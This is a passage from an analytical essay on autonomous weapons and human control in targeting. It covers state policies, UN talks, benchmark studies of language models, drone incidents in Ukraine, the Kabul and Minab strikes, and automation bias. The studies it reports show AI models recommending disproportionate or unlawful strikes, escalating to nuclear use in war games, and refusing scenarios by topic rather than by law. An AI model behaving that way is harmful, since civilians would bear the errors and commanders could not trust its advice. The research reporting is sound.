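Britain states the fourth view more openly than the United States does. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon as it operates or control it beforehand by setting limits on its operation. A commander who confines a weapon to ten square kilometres for one hour could meet this standard without watching it. Britain also says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but it may not count a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own within such limits as fully autonomous.

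Australia spreads the human decision over a longer period. In a paper for the UN talks in 2019, it described a "system of control" that runs from a weapon's design and legal review through training and targeting orders to checks after use. A fault that the engineers miss may then be found in the legal review or in training. But each person can also more easily assume that someone else has dealt with the ethical question.

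The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the standards published by Australia's partners and finds three different policy wordings with the same legal basis. The differences could matter in a coalition, where an Australian officer might receive a target from an American system and pass it to a British crew, each working under a different description of what a person has to do. The site also offers five sets of draft procedures for units, because official doctrine has not yet supplied them.

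### The Red Cross's line between people and objects

Since 2021 the Red Cross has asked governments for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there were no civilians. Users would have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks, and be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time.

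The proposal combines three of the four views. The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses the worry that machines cannot cope with unfamiliar situations. The rules for attacking objects rely on a commander's judgement before launch, with tighter limits than the American directive sets. The ban on targeting people rests partly on the ethical argument that a machine should not make that decision at all.

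The prohibition also has a legal basis, which may be more persuasive than the arguments from dignity. A tank usually remains a military object until somebody abandons or destroys it, whereas a person's status can change within minutes. A commander can therefore predict much more about the tanks in a valley than about the people in it. Someone who rejects every argument from dignity could still support the prohibition for this reason, though probably only until machines could recognise such changes reliably.

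The line would be hard to enforce. A software change could switch a drone from attacking vehicles to attacking people, and an inspector looking at the hardware would see no difference. People would also disagree about what a weapon is aimed at, because a weapon that attacks motorcycles is in practice a weapon against people if infantry ride motorcycles to battle.

The ICRC published its latest case on its law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, less than two weeks after governments met in Geneva. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026) calls for an urgent return to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Its subtitle refers to the need to "revisit" the prohibition, which suggests concern that governments have neglected the idea.

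### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026, as Just Security notes. Instead, on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules, as the news outlet The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to draw up a text.

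A working draft that the experts discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Judgement" is the American term and "control" is the one campaigners prefer, and they differ in meaning. A commander can exercise judgement before launch and then lose contact with the weapon. "Control" may mean that somebody must be able to stop it, although British policy shows that a government can also read the word to cover limits set in advance. "Context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in the American directive.

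There is more agreement on practical measures. In a report adopted in 2023, the experts listed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. A commander uses such limits to answer the questions in advance, so the fourth view is already part of the talks. A general ban on weapons aimed at people has much less support among the major military powers.

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not support a ban. In 2018 it argued that automatically identifying and selecting targets could make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. It has preferred voluntary commitments, such as a 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI that 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. Before the Geneva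 decision, it proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The governments did not decide whether the new rules will be legally binding. If they are not, a state could endorse human judgement and control in Geneva and still field a weapon that nobody can call back. Binding rules would restrain only the states that joined. The consensus rule also gives the most reluctant governments strong influence over the drafting, so a treaty that the United States and Russia could both accept might require little more than their own policies already do.

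## How well AI systems make such judgements

Anthropic kept its model out of fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that the model was not reliable enough, a claim researchers can test. They have asked language models to plan attacks, carry out unlawful requests, settle moral dilemmas and lead countries through nuclear crises, and have built triage software designed to make the decisions a particular medic would. Autonomous drones have also reportedly killed people in two cases in Ukraine, though we can learn less about machine judgement from these cases than one might expect.

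### Tests on the law of armed conflict

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested the legal question on 136 engagements from conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries, places and weapons, and asked nine models for a course of action. The written scenarios include human shields, cultural sites, and military targets beside protected buildings. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to grade the answers. The compliance score is how often a recommendation respected a legal constraint when one applied.

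| Model | Type | Compliance (%) | Constraints mentioned (%) | Scenarios refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Large, commercial | 92.0 | 90.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Large, commercial | 88.5 | 84.1 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large, commercial | 85.0 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large, open | 82.2 | 78.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Large, open | 79.0 | 75.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Large, open | 75.6 | 70.1 | 5.1 |
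| Qwen3.5-4B | Small | 38.5 | 30.2 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Small | 35.0 | 28.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Small | 31.0 | 25.4 | 1.5 |

Even the best model recommended something unlawful in about one in twelve cases where a constraint applied. Only models were tested, so the scores don't show whether a staff officer with the same text would have done better. Three of the tested models, including the top two, were also graders. The checklists limit favouritism, and Gemini came third without being a grader, but a panel of lawyers would have been more convincing.

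Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites (27%) and indiscriminate attacks on civilians (19%). Judging proportionality is the part of the legal question that least resembles recognising objects. The commercial models mostly misjudged difficult trade-offs, while the small ones often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

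Every model complied more often than it mentioned the relevant constraint, so some lawful recommendations probably came from models that had not identified the constraint. Schieman raised this possibility when he distinguished behaviour that complies with the law from following the law. A commander would have little reason to expect such a model to comply in an unfamiliar case.

All the commercial models refused the scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any based on conflicts in the former Soviet Union, although the violence and humanitarian problems were comparable. Li and colleagues infer that refusals come from filters on sensitive topics and are unrelated to legal compliance. That conclusion is too strong, because refusal and legal compliance rates have a correlation of about 0.7 across the nine models in their own data. Still, an officer could hardly rely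 on refusals as a safeguard if they depend on which conflict a scenario resembles.

The researchers also found that the models did worse in cluttered places, as Ramos would expect. On a 0-to-1 scale of tactical quality, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in towns, while DeepSeek's score fell from 0.85 to 0.64. The models did much worse when the researchers deleted parts of the scenarios. Having a model reason before answering reduced violations.

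In each of these scenarios the model made one decision, but a campaign involves many. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for countries over many turns, choosing from a catalogue of actions. All three models sometimes targeted civilian objects, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an armed force's choice of model would affect its legal risk.

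Drinkall also gave strikes a simulated casualty value, based on the figures armed forces use for expected civilian deaths. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This rise matters ethically as well as legally, because a commander may set a limit on expected deaths well below what the law would allow. A model could also pass a test of single decisions and still become more tolerant of civilian deaths as a conflict goes on. Drinkall does not claim that these unmodified models predict how a system adapted for military use would behave, and all three are now old.

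A simpler test is whether a model will refuse a plainly unlawful request. John Mavi and colleagues tried this on eight models in *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), and most refused. They refused less reliably when the request used technical language or asked for computer code. This is a weakness because a person who wants help with a war crime may well ask for a targeting script without describing the crime. A program that refused every military request would also pass this test perfectly, but soldiers have to refuse unlawful orders and still carry out lawful ones that look much like them.

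### Moral reasoning outside war

Researchers have studied the ethical question mostly through civilian dilemmas. For *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 moral scenarios and had experts in moral philosophy write more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about them, such as identifying a relevant consideration or weighing a trade-off. A model gets limited credit for reaching an acceptable conclusion through bad reasoning, because the criteria cover the reasoning as well as the answer. The models were much better at avoiding harmful recommendations than at reasoning logically to the recommendations they made. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did, so a defence ministry could not infer from a model's success in mathematics that it would weigh a civilian's life sensibly.

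Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's answers to 50 dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than those of The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This shows that a model can write moral advice that readers respect, but not that the advice was right, and readers may have been responding partly to tone. The people who wrote to the column had also already picked out the relevant facts, so GPT-4o didn't have to.

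A 2025 study in the journal *PNAS* by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder is more troubling for military use. They compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a rule conflicted with the greater good, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, a preference psychologists call omission bias. A second experiment, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", however the question was worded.

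Suppose a model with this second bias is advising the patrol that has a lone sentry in its sights. It tends to answer no when asked whether the patrol should shoot, and also when asked whether the patrol should hold its fire. An officer could therefore get either recommendation on the same facts by rewording the question, perhaps without noticing. Cheung and colleagues found the same biases in everyday dilemmas taken from an internet forum, and traced them to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so different training might remove them. A bias towards inaction would be a poor guide when a truck bomb is heading for a clinic, though it might seem welcome in a weapon.

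### Triage software modelled on a chosen medic

In 2022, before ASIMOV, DARPA announced a programme called In the Moment, which took a different approach. In some medical emergencies, experienced people disagree about whom to treat first, and no answer is clearly correct. DARPA therefore set out to build software that would decide as a particular trusted person would, and to find out whether this made people more willing to delegate decisions to it.

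For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Brian Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios around six attributes on which decision-makers differ, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert. On moral desert, for example, one medic might treat an injured attacker after his victim, while another would consider only their wounds. The researchers described the desired attribute to the model in a prompt, asked for a decision several times, and combined the answers in a weighted vote. They used fairly small open models, including versions of Falcon, Mistral and Llama 2, and showed that this method could shift decisions towards a chosen attribute without retraining.

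This tests the ethical question more directly than anything in the legal studies, although nobody in it decides to kill. It also suits a question on which good soldiers disagree. Robert Graves refused to shoot the bathing German, but his sergeant was willing to, and a machine could be made to resemble either man. Somebody would still have to choose which one, and that choice would apply wherever the army sent the machine. An enemy would also disguise himself to mislead the machine, which a medic's patients don't usually do to triage software.

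DARPA's plan for judging the results was better than most. Matt Turek, who then managed the programme, said in 2022 that triage professionals would compare decisions without knowing whether they came from software aligned with a person, ordinary software, or a human being. They would then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. Their answers would measure trust, which can be misplaced, but would not be biased by knowing which decisions came from AI.

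### Nuclear war games

War games involve decisions made far above a patrol leader's level. They mostly test whether a model will show restraint, so they are closer to the ethical question than the legal one. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models act for countries in simulated conflicts, and all five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each move had a value on an escalation ladder that ended at 1,000, for all-out nuclear war. Every model threatened to use nuclear weapons. Claude never went above 850. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did once, by the fourth turn of a game about a possible first strike. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. Two of its games ended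 in all-out war, but only because simulated accidents raised its choices of 950 and 725 to 1,000. No losing model offered even a symbolic concession.

GPT-5.2 twice chose a level high enough that an accident could destroy the world, although it did not choose that outcome itself. A careful leader would have allowed for accidents before going that high.

Cheung and colleagues found language models too reluctant to act, which is a reason not to conclude that such models are warlike. The two results involve different models, so they may not conflict. The setting probably also matters a good deal. In one study the model gives advice about a person who may be harmed, and in the other it has an opponent and a contest to win. If the setting does matter, a good score on moral dilemmas is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it is instructed to act as a commander.

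People escalate in war games too. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had language models simulate the teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly in particular actions. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know how much of the escalation in a simulation comes from the model and how much from the game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends model testing beyond escalation to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

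### The drones near Bakhmut

The first people reportedly killed by fully autonomous drones were Russian soldiers in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the attack took place near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 but became public only in June 2026. Ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI, and struck without anyone approving the final choice. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports "at least two" deaths.

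The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with a commercial reason to advertise what drones can do, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said Ukrainian forces are testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently. His statement makes Kokhanovskyy's account more plausible but doesn't verify it.

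If the story is true, people chose the area and the time, and the drones chose what to hit within it. Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". On this description the drones had little to judge, because whoever launched them had already decided that anyone there could be killed. The legal question therefore depended on whether that person had good grounds for thinking that the area contained only enemy fighters. The software needed to find soldiers, and nothing in the public account suggests that it could have recognised one who was wounded or surrendering.

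Nobody can work out an error rate either, because the reports don't describe what else the drones saw, what they passed over, or whether every person they hit was a lawful target. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator's log or video. Having so little reliance on a data link lets such a drone fly through jamming, but it also makes the drone's decisions difficult to investigate.

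### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is much better for the July 2026 attack in Zaporizhzhia that Moffett described. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the fullest account, reports in the *New York Times* that operators programmed the drone to fly to that particular station and then find its exact target itself, most likely a propane tank. The drone hit a wall on the way in and exploded.

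The evidence that the drone acted alone has several parts, which do not all prove the same thing:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. This suggests that no pilot was steering by radio.
- Inside were Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. These can run image-recognition software, but they can also do simpler jobs.
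- One computer, which was not encrypted, held images of the terrain. They would let a drone keep to its route by comparing them with what its camera saw.
- Ukrainian experts who examined the code found the kinds of object that the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

The first three findings would also fit a drone that only navigated by camera to a point chosen in advance. Only the code shows that the machine was meant to select its own target, and the public depends on Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia, for information about the code. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article, but Kramer reports that the forensic team examined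 that wreckage. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considers the Nvidia computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

The drone was most likely autonomous only in the limited sense that it could pick out a tank at a place its operators had chosen. It did not decide to kill the three people, or even to attack a petrol station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and concludes that it is hard to hold anyone legally responsible for the deaths. But Sparrow pointed out that people had also chosen the petrol station. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres.

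The deaths are poor evidence that machines misjudge people, because this drone apparently made no judgements about people. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". With better steering, it would have missed the wall and hit a propane tank while people ran for shelter nearby. Phelps's empirical claim fits this drone well, since its makers had not designed it to take those people into account and it had no way of doing so.

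### Large models and small drones

The studies and the incidents concern different machines. The models that can discuss proportionality are large and run in data centres, while the software on a small drone usually recognises a few kinds of object. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that such software can lock on to a target about one kilometre away on average in combat, up from 300 metres earlier, and can see through some decoys and camouflage that would deceive a person. It needs constant updates as the enemy adapts. The software can do all this without access to the rules of engagement or any representation of what a ceasefire is.

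Size is the main obstacle to putting a better model on the drone. The largest Qwen model in the table has 397 billion parameters and needs about 200 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits, or 1.5 gigabytes at four.

Li and colleagues measured how much worse small models perform than larger ones. They ran the three small models on a gaming laptop, which is much more powerful than a computer costing a few hundred dollars. When they compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits to four, its legal compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. Compression also cut the other two models' compliance by more than half. Two of the three small models date from 2024, but the newest, Qwen3.5-4B, did only slightly better than the others, so age explains little of the gap.

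The small models were also slow. Uncompressed, they took 27 to 31 seconds on average to reach a decision. A drone typically locks on to its target from a kilometre away. At 100 kilometres an hour it covers that distance in 36 seconds, so it would be close to the target before the model had finished. It could circle and wait, but then somebody might shoot it down.

A drone could instead send its pictures to a large model by radio, but enemies can jam or trace a radio link, and avoiding it is much of the reason for making the drone autonomous. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that captured Russian V2U drones had no equipment for operator control, chose targets independently, and apparently coordinated with one another by visual markings. Larger aircraft can carry larger computers, and small models are likely to improve, so the gap may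 narrow. For now, the results for large models apply mainly to software that advises officers at a headquarters, the use Drinkall had in mind.

Even if a drone could carry the best model available, another gap would remain, because the studies of law and morality gave the models written descriptions. If a description mentions a hospital beside the depot, someone has already noticed the hospital, recognised it and thought it worth mentioning. A drone would have to identify the hospital from a grainy picture of a roof and recognise that it matters. The argument from context was largely about noticing the fact that changes the answer, and a written scenario tests this only when the fact is easy to overlook in the text.

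### What a decisive test would require

A better test would start from real engagements in which investigators later established who the people were and what they were doing. Experienced soldiers and the machine would both get the original video, the radio reports, the orders in force and as much time as was available in the engagement. Each could attack, hold fire or ask for more information. The test would have to include cases where attacking was right, since otherwise a machine that never fired would get a perfect score. It should also include matched pairs that differ in one detail, such as the girl with the goats, shown once with her radio and once without it.

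The judges should not know whether a person or a machine gave an answer, but they may be able to guess. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 Americans moral explanations by people and by a language model. The participants rated the model's explanations higher, but they could also identify the source better than chance. Testers could make guessing harder by having someone rewrite every answer in the same short military format, giving the decision, the weapon, the time and the main reason.

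The legal question needs one score for how often the person attacked turned out to be protected, and another for whether the decision was reasonable given the information available at the time. The second is needed because an honest mistake can be lawful. For the ethical question, the judges could say whether a good officer might have made each decision. They could score the moral question in a similar way, based on the choice of weapon, the timing, and any warning or offer of surrender.

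The test would also have to be large. Even if a machine made no mistakes in 136 cases, its true error rate could be about 2%, which is far too high for a weapon that makes thousands of decisions. If soldiers wrongly attacked in 5% of cases and the machine in 2.5%, testers would need roughly 900 cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

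Armed forces hold most of the footage, so outsiders could not easily run such a test without their help. They also tend to investigate attacks that went wrong, and may keep no record of attacks that somebody decided against. Without many records of decisions not to attack, the test could not show whether a machine holds its fire when a good soldier would.

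## Whether people answer the questions better

Phelps's case for reserving the ethical and moral questions for people is good only if people do answer them, and reasonably well. There are few records of decisions not to attack, so most of the evidence comes from what soldiers say about themselves, strikes that went wrong, and experiments in which people check a machine's advice.

### What troops in Iraq said about civilians

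In 2006 the US Army sent its fourth Mental Health Advisory Team to Iraq, the first of these teams to ask about battlefield ethics. It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The table gives some results from the team's final report, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006).

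| Answer | Soldiers (%) | Marines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47 | 38 |
| Troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17 | 17 |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41 | 44 |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55 | 40 |
| Had needlessly damaged or destroyed Iraqi property | 9 | 12 |
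| Had needlessly hit or kicked a non-combatant | 4 | 7 |
| Had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 28 | 31 |

Troops who were very angry or had seen a lot of combat were nearly twice as likely as others to mistreat civilians. Those who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a civilian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

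In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, said of the results that troops with angry thoughts "did not act on them", and she credited their leaders and training. She may have been right about torture, but roughly a tenth of the troops had admitted mistreating civilians or their property.

These answers mostly describe attitudes, and a marine who thinks little of Iraqis may still hold his fire when the rules require it. Some troops may also have balked at the word "all" because they had come under fire from people dressed as civilians. The answers about reporting are harder to discount. In this survey, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not say they would report a comrade even for killing an innocent person, whereas people who want a human in every decision often assume that a soldier who sees something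 wrong will object.

Training seems to help. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) studied an American infantry brigade in Iraq whose leaders trained their soldiers by showing and discussing film scenes. Before the training, 13.6% of soldiers in a random sample said they had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily. Three months after it, 5.0% of a second sample said so. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%.

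The researchers had no untrained brigade for comparison, and violence in Iraq had fallen considerably since the summer of 2007. Less fighting may explain part of the improvement, because the intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else they measured. PTSD did not predict misconduct once they took combat into account. Even after the training, about four soldiers in ten were unwilling to report the mistreatment of a civilian. Since 97% of soldiers said the training had made clear how to behave towards non-combatants, most of those unwilling to report knew what the Army expected of them.

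### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later US forces were expecting another attack. Intelligence reports had mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city, and drone crews followed one for about eight hours. The driver stopped at a building that analysts linked to Islamic State, and later men loaded containers into the car. When it parked in a courtyard, the strike cell commander authorised a missile strike, believing the car held a bomb meant for the airport.

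The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted the mistake in less than a month. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) contrasts that speed with the Pentagon's later silence about Iran.

Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the crews suspected the car, they interpreted every errand as part of the plot. Said also found that the drone's video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though he thought somebody watching in real time could easily have missed the child. His public findings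 don't attribute any role in the strike to AI.

If Said was right about the law, the commander met the legal standard even though he got the facts wrong. He had the "reasonable certainty" that American rules commonly require. His answer to the ethical question is hard to fault on the facts as he understood them, since a car bomb at a crowded airport might have killed hundreds. He seems to have considered the moral question too. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, said the crew fired while the car was stationary partly to reduce the danger to civilians. That would have been a sensible way to strike a car bomb, but it was a terrible choice here because the car was outside a family's home.

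Ramos had consistent reports from his snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts. Like him, the commander needed somebody to doubt the evidence. Said recommended, among other things, having a person in the room whose job is to challenge the prevailing view. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone, so Ahmadi's relatives never saw an individual held to account, even though people had made every choice.

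### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile struck a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, and 123 of them were children aged 13 or younger, according to the Associated Press. Teachers had heard that Tehran was being bombed and were phoning parents to collect their children when the school was hit.

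The building once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images show that Iran had walled it off by 2015 and gave it separate entrances soon afterwards, and a play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that the building was nevertheless on the American target list. One person told the newspaper that the list described it as a factory, while another said that an arms depot in the same area was a target.

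About seven years before the attack, an American government analyst identified the building as a school, but the discovery never reached the people who developed targets, a US official told the Associated Press. Wes Bryant, who used to assess civilian harm for the Pentagon, said his colleagues knew that the no-strike list was out of date. Work on updating it stopped when Hegseth cut the office responsible.

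In the CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports the most damaging allegation, that senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the officers did so for "expediency", because they needed targets quickly at the start of the war. A US official gave Cohen a broader explanation, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

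In March the Washington Post could not establish who had approved the school as a target. A three-star commander or someone more senior usually approves a target after lawyers have reviewed it. The head of Central Command received the investigators' first report in April but submitted nothing to Congress for months, and the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was responsible.

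AI's role remains unclear. Maven, the Pentagon's system for combining intelligence, ran partly on Claude. It suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But a former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the building had not already been on an older list. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI or other software was to blame, but that officials thought human error more likely. It also reported that Claude does not directly create targets.

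Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that it is too narrow to ask whether an AI system mistook the school for a military site, because the software is one part of a larger process run by people. This seems right whatever the investigators find. US forces hit about 5,500 targets in the first 12 days, about 460 a day. Software that proposes targets faster gives reviewers less time for each one unless the army also hires more reviewers. Admiral Cooper told the public that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". If Cohen's sources are right, humans did make the final decision about the school, knowing that their information was old.

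People failed the legal question first, by not meeting the duty to verify targets, as Human Rights Watch pointed out in its response to the strike. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, explains that when the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are out of date, officers are expected to check them against newer material from the agency that handles satellite imagery. A feasible check would surely have found the playground, which anyone could see online.

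The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further. It argues that the breach was so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be difficult to deny that those responsible at least consciously accepted the risk of attacking civilians. The public evidence doesn't quite support this yet. Officers who ignore a warning that a long list is out of date know that some entries are probably wrong, but they may not know that one of them is a school.

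People also answered the ethical question badly. Somebody had to decide whether hitting the building that morning was worth the risk of relying on an unchecked label, when the building would still have been there a week later. On the moral question, even a commander who believed it was a factory could have asked for an attack at night, when fewer people would have been inside. The need for surprise may have ruled that out for the opening targets, but it is hard to see why it would have done so for a factory.

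### People who check a machine's proposals

In Minab, commanders reportedly dismissed warnings from a database. Researchers more often worry about people trusting a system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it to include accepting the output even when other information contradicts it.

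Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the effect in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation. Students who watched the instruments unaided responded to 97% of the events that mattered. Others had the same instruments and a computer that usually alerted them to these events. When the computer missed one, they responded only 59% of the time. When it gave them a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, most of them followed it.

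Colin Holbrook and colleagues applied the idea to decisions about killing in a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*. To make the 558 participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction that drone strikes cause. Each participant then saw a quick series of aerial photographs, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One of the photographs reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say which it showed. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could reconsider before choosing whether to fire a missile.

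The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement more than half the time in the first experiment and about two thirds of the time in the second. Their first answers were right in about 70% of cases, but their final answers were right in only about 50%, no better than chance. The participants were not soldiers, and no lives were at stake. It was reasonable for them to take advice, since they had little to go on except a fading memory of a photograph, but they gave too much weight to an adviser whose reliability they could not judge.

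Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most prone to automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

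A one-day course on a new targeting program may therefore move an officer from the cautious group to the overconfident one. But the sample represented the general public, and officers have professional training and would be held responsible for a bad strike. Whether that makes them more careful probably depends on their organisation. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot air defence system with the Navy's Aegis, which do similar work under different doctrine and training. The Army relied more heavily on its system's automatic mode. In 2003, Patriot attacks on allied aircraft killed three airmen.

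Deferring to a machine isn't always a mistake. Suppose, for example, that a program proposes 1,000 targets, of whom 900 are fighters and 100 are civilians, and an officer reviews each one. The officer's own first judgement is right 70% of the time for both groups.

| When the officer first disagrees with the program | Civilians attacked | Fighters wrongly rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
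| Always keeps to the first judgement | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Gives way two thirds of the time | 77 | 90 | 167 |
| Always gives way | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The officer is there to protect the 100 civilians, and the more the officer defers to the program, the more of them die. Deferring would make sense if the army counted every mistake equally, since the program is more accurate overall. A good accuracy score can also be misleading, because the better the program becomes, the more reasonable it seems to stop checking it, and then no one stops the mistakes that remain.

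Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* concludes that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and sometimes over-rely on it. This understates the machine's contribution to the risk, because over-reliance can be fatal only if the system is sometimes wrong. But the conclusion is a fair warning to anyone who thinks adding a person to the process solves the problem.

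### Lavender

The best-known account of such checking in a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

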